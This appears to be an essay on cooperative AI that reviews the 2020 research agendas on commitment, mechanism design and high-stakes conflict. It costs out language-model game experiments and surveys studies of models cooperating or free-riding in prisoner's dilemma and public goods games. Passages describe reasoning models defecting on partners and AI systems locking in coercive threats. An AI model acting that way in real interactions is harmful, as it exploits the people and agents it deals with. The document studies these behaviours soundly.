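# Cheap language-model game experiments and their effect on research choices in cooperative AI

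## The problems posed in 2020 and the claim that research moved away from them

Cooperative AI is the study of how machines, and the people and organisations they act for, can reach outcomes that leave them all better off. It draws on game theory, economics and political science as well as machine learning. Researchers had worked on parts of the subject for decades, but much of the field's current form dates from 2020, when three groups published agendas on how AI systems serving different people might cooperate or come into conflict.

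Since 2023, researchers in the field have been able to run a much cheaper kind of study, the language-model game experiment. A researcher gives language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) the rules and payoffs of a game as text and records the moves they choose. In a typical experiment, Akata and colleagues had language models play repeated two-player games. Anybody with paid access to a model can run a simple version in an afternoon. Because these experiments are so easy to run, researchers may have drifted toward simple, well-known games and away from three harder problems in the 2020 agendas: credible commitment, mechanism design and high-stakes conflict.

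### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

Game theorists describe an interaction by listing the players, the actions open to each, and what each player gets from every combination of actions. When there are two players with two actions each, the list fits into a table called a payoff matrix. In the prisoner's dilemma below, Anna chooses the row and Ben chooses the column, and neither knows the other's choice. Each cell shows Anna's payoff first and Ben's second.

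| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Anna defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives her more whatever Ben does, so game theorists call it a dominant action. The same reasoning holds for Ben, so both defect and each gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Although Anna and Ben each choose sensibly, mutual cooperation would give each of them 2. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would therefore be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

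A social dilemma is any game like this, where each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term a little more widely and splits the temptation to defect into two quantities. Greed is the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator (3 − 2 in the table), and fear is the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector (1 − 0). The prisoner's dilemma contains both. Stag Hunt contains only fear. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone goes hungry, so a hunter who doubts the other hunts hare instead. Chicken contains only greed. Two drivers race toward each other, each wanting the other to swerve, and they crash if neither does.

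In a public goods game, each player decides how much of their money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. With four players and a doubled pot, a player gets back only half of each coin they put in. Each player therefore does best by giving nothing, although all would double their money if everyone gave everything.

Repeating the game changes these results. If Anna and Ben expect to keep meeting, with no known last round, and care enough about later payoffs, they can sustain cooperation by playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

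### Three agendas

Clifton wrote the agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale. The agenda is about catastrophic failures of cooperation among parties that have AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Those parties might be autonomous systems, or people using narrow but powerful tools. In a preface, the Center said that strategic threats may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

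Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, started from the risk of human extinction. They describe the use of AI as delegation and sort cases by the number of humans and systems involved. They observe that most earlier technical work on catastrophic risk dealt with one human stakeholder and one system. They doubt that such an arrangement would last long, because once someone can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its makers will have reason to sell copies, and rivals will try to build their own. The result is several principals (the people or organisations on whose behalf an agent acts) delegating to several interacting systems. They cite the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, to which the trading algorithms of competing firms contributed, as a warning of what such interaction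 can do. Nine of their twenty-nine research directions concern more than one principal.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, was the last and broadest of the agendas, appearing in December. It organised the field around four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding covers the consequences of one's actions and the beliefs, preferences and likely behaviour of others. The paper's example is a pair of researchers choosing a topic. One would take either topic in order to work together, but may pick the wrong one without knowing which the other prefers. The stag hunters need communication, because if one says "stag" and the other believes it, both have reason to follow through. Communication helps less in Chicken, where each driver can pretend not to have heard.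 Commitment is for cases where lack of information is not the obstacle. Institutions range from the convention of driving on one side of the road to a constitution.

The three documents were written for different reasons, as the Center on Long-Term Risk later noted about the other two, but they overlap heavily on the problems described below.

### Commitment

Commitment means binding oneself in advance to an action or a conditional policy in a way that others can believe. Anna and Ben already know everything about their game, so, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, neither better understanding nor more talk will help them, but a conditional commitment can. If Anna commits to cooperating no matter what, Ben defects and collects 3. If she commits to cooperating if and only if he does, Ben gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates.

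So an unconditional commitment fails where a conditional one succeeds. Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish unilateral commitments, which a party can make alone, from multilateral ones, which take effect only once several parties consent, as with a legal contract. Unilateral unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, because any step that is hard to reverse will do. Unilateral conditional ones are much harder, probably because they tie a party to a whole pattern of behaviour. Sometimes a set of them works much like a contract. For example, a group of US states has promised its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same.

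For AI systems, a solution would have to let an agent bind itself to a policy that depends on what others do. It would also have to let those others check that the binding will hold even when the agent would gain by breaking it, which is the harder part. Clifton discusses program games, which Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and a player who submits anything else does no better. But two programs of this kind will defect on each other if they differ by even one character. Critch had shown by 2019 that programs can instead cooperate by proving theorems about one another's behaviour. Even then, an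 agent might not do what its program dictates. Clifton imagines two robots that make their moves by pressing a button, and asks how either can know that the other's finger will follow its program. Most of the theory also covered only two players and one round.

Progress on commitment could also do harm, because people can use commitments to coerce each other. In Chicken, a driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, so both drivers have reason to do it first, and if both do it they crash. Clifton calls this dynamic a commitment race, a term he takes from Daniel Kokotajlo. In a later agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that several AI systems could similarly lock in incompatible demands. Dafoe and colleagues tentatively suggest that multilateral commitment devices may favour cooperation over coercion. The contracts that experimenters later offered to language models are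 devices of this kind.

### Mechanism design

Mechanism design means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested players produce a good outcome, without changing the players themselves. Auctions are the standard example. If the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, everyone has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, bidding less no longer lowers the price they pay, so each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them, and the item goes to whoever values it most.

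A solution would have to get people or machines to reveal what they privately know and want, and then pick an outcome that is good by a standard they accept. Economists have proved that this is often impossible to do in full. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that in general no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions without making one voter a dictator. Dafoe and colleagues describe "islands of possibility" where preferences have a convenient structure, as when the players can compensate each other in money. They ask whether conditions like Arrow's are the right ones for groups that mix humans and machines. They also suggest stating an institution's goals and letting a learning system design the rules, though this could produce rules that work well but that no voter can understand.

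Critch and Krueger describe the problem as one of shared control. Developers have a reason to race if the first to build a powerful system gets to decide how it is used. A system that several principals could instruct jointly would weaken that reason, provided that they were willing to tell it what they believe and want, and did not regret doing so. The simplest form of shared control is a program that will not run until several people have entered their passwords. Subtler forms run into disagreements about facts and values that discussion may not settle. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Dafoe and colleagues cite, conjectures that "changing the game" is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. If he is right, a field that mostly studies play under fixed rules is working on the easier kind of problem.

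### High-stakes conflict

High-stakes conflict covers threats, coercion, bargaining failure and escalation that would be very harmful. Clifton approaches it through the old puzzle of why rational parties ever go to war. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there ought to be a settlement that both would prefer. In 1995, Fearon gave three possible reasons why they fight anyway: they may be unable to trust each other to keep to a settlement, they may have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may want something that they cannot divide.

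Clifton plays down the last of these with an example from Robert Powell, which can be illustrated with numbers. Two countries dispute a territory worth 10 to each of them. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 2. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 to the first country and 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 to the second. If both trust a simulator that gives the same odds, they can let one simulated war decide who gets the whole territory. This raises their expected payoffs to 6 and 4 without dividing the territory.

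The example works only because both sides trust the simulator and will abide by its result, so the two other reasons remain. A state that expects to grow stronger may be unable to promise credibly that it will honour today's terms later. Its rival may then prefer to attack while it still can, as Clifton explained in a comment on the version of the agenda posted for the Effective Altruism Foundation. Private information is no easier to deal with. Clifton cites a result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay for two-party crises in which either side may reject a settlement. In these crises, peace is available only if war is costly enough, because the terms must give each side what it could expect from war at its strongest. The result also assumes that the parties know each other's costs and agree on how strength translates into odds of winning, and Clifton doubts that they usually would.

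Commitment also matters for threats. In one of Clifton's games, a target that gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Once the target has refused, the threatener has nothing to gain by carrying out the threat, so the target can ignore it unless the threatener has committed to it beforehand. One proposal is for the target to adopt a surrogate goal, which it credibly acts as if it values but does not really value, so that the threatener threatens that goal instead. Whether this would work depends on the threatener believing that the target values the new goal, and on that goal not inviting many more threats.

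A solution therefore has to provide a way of bargaining that both sides prefer to fighting, even when they are wrong about each other, and that does not reward threats. Researchers cannot stage a catastrophe to test such a solution, so any experiment will have to use smaller stakes and leave open how far the result applies to larger ones.

### The methods expected in 2020

Dafoe and colleagues wrote from a background in deep learning and reinforcement learning, so the experiments they describe mainly use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which researchers train several agents by reward in a shared environment. They wanted environments where cooperation is crucial to success, learnable and measurable, and their examples include gridworlds (simple two-dimensional maps), the card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy. Clifton expected a good deal of theory, case studies of nuclear deterrence,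 ransomware and hostage-taking, and work on how different training regimes affect the way agents behave towards each other. Critch and Krueger suggested separate methods for each research direction. To study which roles humans could keep in an economy of machines, for example, they proposed starting with computer models of human reasoning, borrowed from cognitive science, as stand-ins for people.

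Dafoe and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-3 as the state of the art in generating text, and they discuss language models as a way to build chatbots and writing assistants. General access to capable models through an API, which lets a researcher's program send text to a company's model and get a reply, came later. We therefore can't tell whether they would have wanted language-model game experiments from the fact that they didn't plan for them.

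### Three claims in one

Dafoe and colleagues had themselves made an earlier form of the drift claim, complaining that the field gave too much attention to zero-sum games such as chess and Go, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Using keywords to sort papers, they found that machine learning and reinforcement learning papers directed around 10 to 15 per cent of their citations of multi-agent work to studies of pure conflict, against 2 per cent for economics and 4 per cent for other multi-agent research. This count is rough, but it is stronger support than they had for the cause. They guessed that the reason might be tractability, since a standard computation solves two-player zero-sum games efficiently. They were ambivalent about the harm, calling too much attention to rivalrous games undesirable but also crediting research on poker with a method that later improved results in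 mixed-motive interactions, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

Drift is a change in the mix of problems a field works on that nobody chose on the basis of the problems' merits. The claim that cheap experiments caused a harmful drift requires separate evidence that drift occurred, that cheap experiments caused it, and that it was harmful.

The first claim is that the mix of work changed. Testing this requires counting the studies on each problem before and after 2023 and comparing shares as well as totals. If a field goes from 20 commitment papers out of 100 to 40 out of 400, the number of commitment papers has doubled but their share has halved. Dafoe and colleagues wanted the field to move toward social dilemmas, so using the prisoner's dilemma doesn't by itself put a study outside their agenda, and if the players can sign binding contracts, the study should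 be counted as work on commitment. The baseline has to be what researchers were doing before 2023, because Critch and Krueger declined to rank their directions and a list of open problems doesn't determine how much of a field's effort each should get.

Timing alone cannot establish the second claim, that low cost caused the change. Language models became cheap to study at about the time companies began to deploy them as agents, and researchers might have turned to them because of that deployment even if the experiments had cost ten times as much. Funders' preferences could also have caused the change, as could an influx of newcomers who had never trained a reinforcement learning agent. Evidence that separates these explanations would show researchers choosing differently when costs differ and other things stay much the same, or would at least document the reasons they gave.

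The claim of harm is the hardest to establish because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Cheap studies could do harm through crowding out, where work on one problem falls because people or money moved to another, or by producing results from simple games that mislead those who rely on them. Either harm has to be weighed against what the studies taught, including anything useful for work on the harder problems. A fall in the share of research on those problems cannot settle the question, because it doesn't show what the people running the cheap studies would otherwise have done. A student who gave up a bargaining project to run a prisoner's dilemma experiment may have taken something from research on bargaining, but a student who would otherwise have left the field did not.

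## What a language-model game experiment costs and requires

If cheap language-model game experiments drew researchers away from work on commitment, mechanism design and conflict, they must have required less money, time or skill than that work. They must also have required less for simple games than for harder problems, because otherwise researchers could have used them to study the harder problems instead.

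### One experiment, step by step

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had three OpenAI models play two-player games with two actions each, for ten rounds at a time. They turned each payoff matrix into a prompt, the text that a program sends to a model, with one sentence for each cell. In a prisoner's dilemma between two players, Anna and Ben, one of Anna's four sentences would state that if she chooses J and the other player chooses F, she gets 0 points and the other player gets 3. Ben needs his own prompt, with the payoffs written from his side. They labelled the actions J and F because words like "cooperate" might have influenced the models. Writing these prompts requires a little game theory but no programming.

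A short program then sends both prompts through the API. It must collect both moves before revealing either, since the players have to choose at the same time. Akata and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero and asked for answers of a single token. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word, and companies charge for their models by the token.

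Next the program has to pick out the move from the answer. This is easy when the answer is one letter but harder with newer models that reason at length first, because the program must find the final choice in a longer text and the researcher must decide what to do with a reply that contains no choice.

Once the program has both moves, it looks up the payoffs, adds a sentence about the round to each prompt, and sends the prompts to the models for the next round. The models keep no memory between calls, so this added text is their only record of earlier rounds. After ten rounds the program saves the moves and starts another game. At the end the researcher tabulates how often each model chose each action and how many points it won. Akata and colleagues divided each player's score by the most the player could have won.

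Anyone who can write a loop in Python can run these experiments without training a model or owning special hardware. Akata and colleagues put their code online, so a newcomer can start by editing it. If each call takes 30 seconds and the program sends both players' prompts at once, a ten-round game takes five minutes. A program that runs 50 games at a time finishes about 1,200 in two hours.

### A budget for the full design

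Akata and colleagues report 1,224 games. Three models, each playing every model including itself in both positions, make nine pairings, which implies 136 different games per pairing. Each game has ten rounds and two players, so it takes 20 calls, and all the games together take 24,480. The version later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues), names five models but gives the same number of games. At 136 games per pairing, playing every pairing of five models would take 3,400 games and 68,000 calls.

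Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a list price of $4 per million input tokens (the text a researcher sends) and $20 per million output tokens (the text the model produces), according to Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

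The budget below assumes 500 input tokens a call. Akata and colleagues' example prompt has about 155 words of rules and instructions, and each earlier round adds about 26. The prompt averages about 270 words over ten rounds, so 500 tokens is slightly generous. The budget also assumes that the model produces 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each move, which is a guess.

| | Tokens | Cost with Opus 5.5 | Cost with GPT-6 Astra |
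|---|---|---|---|
| Input (500 a call) | 12.2 million | $49 | $122 |
| Reasoning (2,000 a call) | 49.0 million | $979 | $2,448 |
| Total | 61.2 million | $1,028 | $2,570 |

Reasoning makes up 95 per cent of the total cost. Without reasoning, as in the original design, one-token answers would add only about 50 cents to the $49. But developers cannot switch off Opus 5.5's reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). They can only adjust its reasoning effort. Reasoning would cost $245 at 500 tokens a call and $3,917 at 8,000.

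Few researchers need all 1,224 games. On the same assumptions, one ten-round game costs 84 cents, so a student who only wants to see how Opus 5.5 plays the prisoner's dilemma can run 100 games for $84.

Adding a commitment device to the game would roughly double a small bill. If the players could sign a contract before each round, the program would make perhaps one more call per player, and the prompts would grow by a few sentences. Token prices therefore give researchers little reason to prefer the plain prisoner's dilemma to a small study of commitment. The plain game is easier mainly because somebody else has already designed it. With contracts, the researcher has to decide who may propose one, what terms it may include, and how the program will enforce it.

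### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given level of ability has fallen fast. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined model prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). They estimated that, among models offering the best value at the time, the cost of reaching the same score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on difficult science questions and about 12 on competition mathematics. Their estimate for software repairs is also about 5, but it rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall at all.

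Gundlach and colleagues also mention an earlier estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues that token prices for a given performance may be falling by a factor of between 10 and 1,000 a year. Gundlach's team thinks its own figures are lower partly because it counted the tokens that each model used. A newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens on the same problem. On the science questions, the price fell about 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Researchers who can use a weak model have therefore gained much less than those who need a strong one.

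The cost of using the best model available, by contrast, rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year on the same benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues explain that this is consistent with falling prices. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the bill rises tenfold. Running the software benchmark on some models now costs thousands of dollars. They also report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

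Researchers who study cooperation usually want results on current models, so they pay for this extra reasoning too. Repeating the 2023 experiment on a new model each year may therefore get no cheaper. It remains affordable because the games are short and each move is a single choice.

Cost grows faster than the number of rounds because the program sends the whole history again in every round. If the rules take *b* words and each round adds *h*, a player's prompts over *n* rounds contain *nb* + *hn*(*n* − 1)/2 words in total. With *b* = 155 and *h* = 26, ten rounds take about 2,700 words and a hundred rounds take about 144,000, which is 53 times as many. If both players also write 200 words to each other in each round, ten rounds take about 20,700 words, nearly eight times as many as without conversation, and the researcher also pays for the messages as output. Companies give discounts for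 text that a program has sent before. Franzen gives the price of rereading it as $0.20 per million tokens for Opus 5.5, a twentieth of the normal input price. The discount does not reduce the cost of reasoning.

Short games are cheap to run, whatever their subject. A study in which agents use software tools, search for information and negotiate for hours costs more. Some questions about high-stakes conflict may need such a study, for example whether an agent escalates after a long dispute in which it has had many chances to back down. For those questions, a researcher with a small budget has a financial reason to choose a simple game instead.

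### Training agents for the Melting Pot contest

The experimental alternative researchers had in mind in 2020 was multi-agent reinforcement learning. The 2023 Melting Pot contest gives an idea of what it requires. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, ran the contest with researchers from MIT and Google DeepMind. Its *Cooperative AI Contest* lists $10,000 in prizes, up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants. Teams had from late August to mid-November to develop their agents. They could have up to ten members and submit two entries a day, according to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest.

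Melting Pot is a collection of small two-dimensional worlds, of which the contest used four. In one, eight players play a prisoner's dilemma by walking around a map, collecting objects that stand for cooperating or defecting, and then interacting with someone nearby. In another, called Clean Up, seven players eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, so each would rather leave the cleaning to the others. The agents see their surroundings as a grid of coloured pixels. They have to learn to recognise objects, move around and collect things before they can learn anything about cooperation, whereas a language model can be given the same dilemma in a paragraph of text.

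The contest tested whether agents could cooperate with unfamiliar agents, so the organisers also had to supply these background agents. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes how designers choose a behaviour for each one, work out rewards that produce it, train the agent, and run it for 10 to 30 episodes to check that it behaves as intended. They discard agents that fail this check. For more complicated behaviour, they train several simple behaviours and write a script to switch between them. In a language-model game experiment, by contrast, a player that defects once and then cooperates can be written in a couple of lines of code.

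More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part in the contest. During development 73 teams submitted agents, and 23 went on to the final evaluation, where 8 beat the best existing baseline. The drop in numbers is only weak evidence that the task was hard, because people leave contests for many reasons.

Several of the leading teams give more informative accounts in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*. One team divided the four worlds among its members and met every week, but still gave up on several ideas for lack of time. Another found out on the last day that it had mixed up red and blue in one of the worlds, and did poorly there. A third had to change its rewards halfway through training because its agents attacked each other too often. Two of the leading teams wrote rules for their agents by hand instead of training them. The organisers had also found training slow,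 so they supplied code that shrank the image each agent sees from 88 pixels across to 11. They credit this with letting people with little computing power take part.

The appendix's account of computing covers the size of the credit fund and the servers used for evaluation, but not the teams' spending, so it doesn't show what an entry cost to train. The labour required is clearer, at least for organisers. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar contest in another simulated world. Contributors volunteered well over 1,000 hours during six months of preparation, about half a year of full-time work for one person. The organisers then lost 90 per cent of the computing and technical support they had been promised and had to rewrite their evaluation procedure while the contest was running.

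A student who trains agents in an existing world, starting from somebody else's code, needs far less than this. The gap has probably also narrowed since 2023. Programmers have rewritten a number of multi-agent environments to run entirely on graphics processors, which makes training much faster, and language models can now do some of the programming. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a tester who used the model to convert 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. This is a seller's example, not a measurement, but if such models save even some of the labour of building environments, the cost of reinforcement learning falls too.

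The contest's successor used language-model agents. *The Concordia Contest* proposed to study how such agents cooperate through natural language in complex text-based worlds, where they may have competing interests or misunderstand each other. Language-model experiments can therefore go beyond two-by-two games, although richer worlds reduce the savings.

### Human players and theory

Paying people to play was the established method for game experiments long before language models could play. Akata and colleagues also used it for the journal version, recruiting 195 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person played two ten-round games against GPT-4 and received £3 plus a bonus of up to £2. The payments came to between £585 and £975 for 3,900 moves, or 15 to 25 pence a move, before any fee to the website. At that rate, the 24,480 moves of the main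 experiment would have cost between about £3,700 and £6,100, compared with $1,028 for Opus 5.5 with reasoning.

Money was probably the smaller part of the difference between experiments with people and experiments with only language models. Akata and colleagues had to get ethics approval, build a web page for the game, and check that participants understood the rules. Afterwards they had to tell participants that their opponent had been a machine in both games, because the instructions had said it might be a person. They also discarded the data of 21 players who took more than 20 seconds over a move. A researcher who only studies language models can skip all of this and rerun the experiment the same evening after finding a mistake. But language models playing each other cannot show how people will treat a machine.

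Theory costs even less than a language-model game experiment. The proof that programs can cooperate by proving theorems about one another took no equipment, but it required knowledge of the relevant mathematical logic, and most newcomers would need years of training to do similar work. Since theorists would not have saved money by switching, if low cost drew people into language-model game experiments, it may have done so by giving people without a theorist's training a way to finish a project, or by giving theorists something quicker to do.

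### The work that remains

Even a cheap experiment needs controls for how the prompt is written. Akata and colleagues tried several smaller language models and found that these models chose whichever option the prompt listed first more than 95 per cent of the time. A researcher who always listed cooperation first would have recorded them as near-perfect cooperators. Akata and colleagues left these models out of the main experiment. For GPT-4, they varied the order of the options, used three pairs of letters as labels, and described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. They also tried different cover stories, longer games and payoffs described in words.

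Testing many wordings can use up much of the saving. The three pairs of letters and three kinds of payoff make nine wordings, and running the full design in all nine with Opus 5.5 would cost about $9,250. Akata and colleagues used the nine wordings only for two games, each against one simple strategy. With a single model making ten moves a game, that takes 180 calls and costs less than $8 at the same prices. Models that reason before answering may give different answers to the same prompt, so a single game per pairing doesn't show how much of a result is due to chance. Twenty repetitions of the full design would cost more than $20,000.

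Interpreting the results is harder than paying for the games. GPT-4 kept defecting after its opponent had defected once, and a table of moves can't show why. It might have failed to detect that the opponent had gone back to cooperating. It might also have played well, since defecting throughout is the equilibrium when both players know which round is the last. To test these explanations, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance what the opponent would do, and in another version told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. They took the second idea from research on forgiveness among human players. These extra games would cost a few dollars at most, but choosing them required expertise.

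## What prisoner's dilemma and public goods studies found

Since 2023, researchers have described language models in simple games as unforgiving, more forgiving than people, prone to free-riding, and almost always defecting. These descriptions conflict partly because the models changed and partly because the experiments differed.

### Forgiving and unforgiving players

When Akata and colleagues scored GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by the points they won, the models did well in games of the prisoner's dilemma type. GPT-4 did so mostly by defecting. Against a simple program that defected only in the first round, it never cooperated again. The researchers' changes of wording did not alter this, but when they added one sentence warning that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3. When told the program's moves in advance, it defected in all ten rounds, the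 most profitable reply.

Only 63 of the 1,224 games belonged to the prisoner's dilemma family. The largest group, 396 games, tested coordination between players who prefer different outcomes. In the best-known example, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. People who play this game repeatedly tend to take turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite against a program that alternated, and lost points as a result, even though it could correctly predict the program's next move from round 5 onward when asked. When it had to state a prediction before each move, it began taking turns in round 6. This result is better evidence of GPT-4's weaknesses than its defection in the prisoner's dilemma, which may have been good play.

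A year later, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) reported more forgiving players in *Nicer Than Humans*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Meta's openly available Llama 2 and Llama 3 in prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each model played 100 games against each opponent, which cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 mostly forgave an opponent that defected in less than 30 per cent of rounds. Llama 3 was less forgiving. It cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time with any opponent that ever defected, and almost always with one that never did.

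The length of the games affected the results. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 switched to defecting within five to ten rounds, as it should. But if the prompt contained the whole history, the model then drifted back toward cooperation, and after round 50 it cooperated every time. A ten-round experiment would have ended before this happened. Fontana and colleagues therefore showed the models only the last ten rounds. They also quizzed the models on the rules and the history, since a model that has misread the payoffs may cooperate without being generous.

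Even so, the title of their paper claims more than the design can support. The prompt told the models to collect as many points as possible in the long run. Defecting every round earns the most against an opponent that moves at random, because it doesn't respond to how it is treated. By that standard, forgiving was a mistake and Llama 3 played better than the others. The figures for people came from earlier experiments in which they played other people, who could reward cooperation or retaliate.

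### Reasoning and free-riding

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers. Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to a partner, who receives double. In the public goods game, each of four players puts either 100 points or nothing into a pot, which is then doubled. The players move once, and the prompt sets no goal. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

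| Models (ordinary / reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but the gap varied greatly. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model rarely cooperated, and Claude still cooperated when it reasoned. For those two developers, knowing who made the model would predict its choice much better than knowing whether it reasoned.

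Li and Shirado have better evidence that reasoning itself lowers cooperation, because they also had a single model, GPT-4o, reason through the public goods game in steps. Its cooperation rate fell from 96 per cent with no added steps to 33 per cent with fifteen, with most of the drop coming by five or six. In one run, the last step GPT-4o listed was to ensure self-interest. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

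Groups of four then played for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups gained 740. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at about 58 per cent and ended below 50 per cent. GPT-4o cooperated less as the game went on, while o1 cooperated somewhat more, but not enough to offset GPT-4o's decline. The o1 players earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

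*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a pot multiplied by 1.6. Before contributing, each player chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without these powers. In the first group, a player could spend one token to give another player one or to take three from them. Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, defined as contributing five tokens or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode 69 per cent of the time.

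The results for another OpenAI reasoning model, o3-mini, complicate this account. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. If reasoning by itself caused free-riding, contributions should have fallen. However, the high-effort figure comes from a single run, as do the o1-preview results, because the budget did not cover the five runs that most models received. So even in this field, money sometimes limits the evidence, as it did here for the reasoning models that the paper's title is about.

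*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then found that newer models defect whether they reason or not. It used four one-shot games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Anna and Ben's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning all defected consistently, in most cases every time. The exception was GPT-4o, by far the oldest model tested. It cooperated about half the time, but only about 20 per cent of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text that other models produced while reasoning.

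But GPT-4o's results suggest that some of the change came from differences between the experiments. It contributed 96 times out of 100 in Li and Shirado's experiment and about one time in five in Tewolde and colleagues'. In both public goods games a player gets back half of what they put in, so the incentive was the same. The experiments differed in other ways, including that Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points and had GPT-4o reason before choosing. Running the newer models on Li and Shirado's prompts would help show how much of their defection comes from the instructions rather than the models. At the prices and token counts assumed earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, 100 trials of one game would cost about $4.

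Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points because they were measuring what contracts and other mechanisms would have to overcome. A model that defects in a one-shot dilemma under that instruction is following it, so their result is poor evidence about how the same models would behave without the instruction.

### Comparisons with people

The instruction to maximise points does not make every model defect. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) gave five small open models this instruction, and most of them cooperated more than people do. Both researchers list a high school as their affiliation, which shows how few resources such an experiment now requires.

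Researchers copied the payoffs from a human experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, called the two actions blue and yellow, and had language models play 100 rounds with either a fixed partner or changing partners. The people had cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing ones. This makes sense because a player who will not meet the same partner again has less to gain from building trust. The models did not follow this pattern. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions. Gemma and Falcon stayed above 87 per cent in both, and Gemma's drop from 93 to 88 per cent with changing partners was the largest of any model. Cooperation by Microsoft's Phi rose from 28 per cent with a fixed partner to 50 per cent with changing ones.

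Gao and Raffo apparently ran each model only once per version, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Qwen's perfect record could instead come from the order of the options. The prompt lists blue, the cooperative action, before yellow, and Gao and Raffo describe no version with the order reversed. A model that picks whichever option comes first, as some of the small models that Akata and colleagues tried did, would cooperate every time in this game. The lack of response to changing partners is still informative, because a model that picks the first option regardless is no use as a stand-in for a person.

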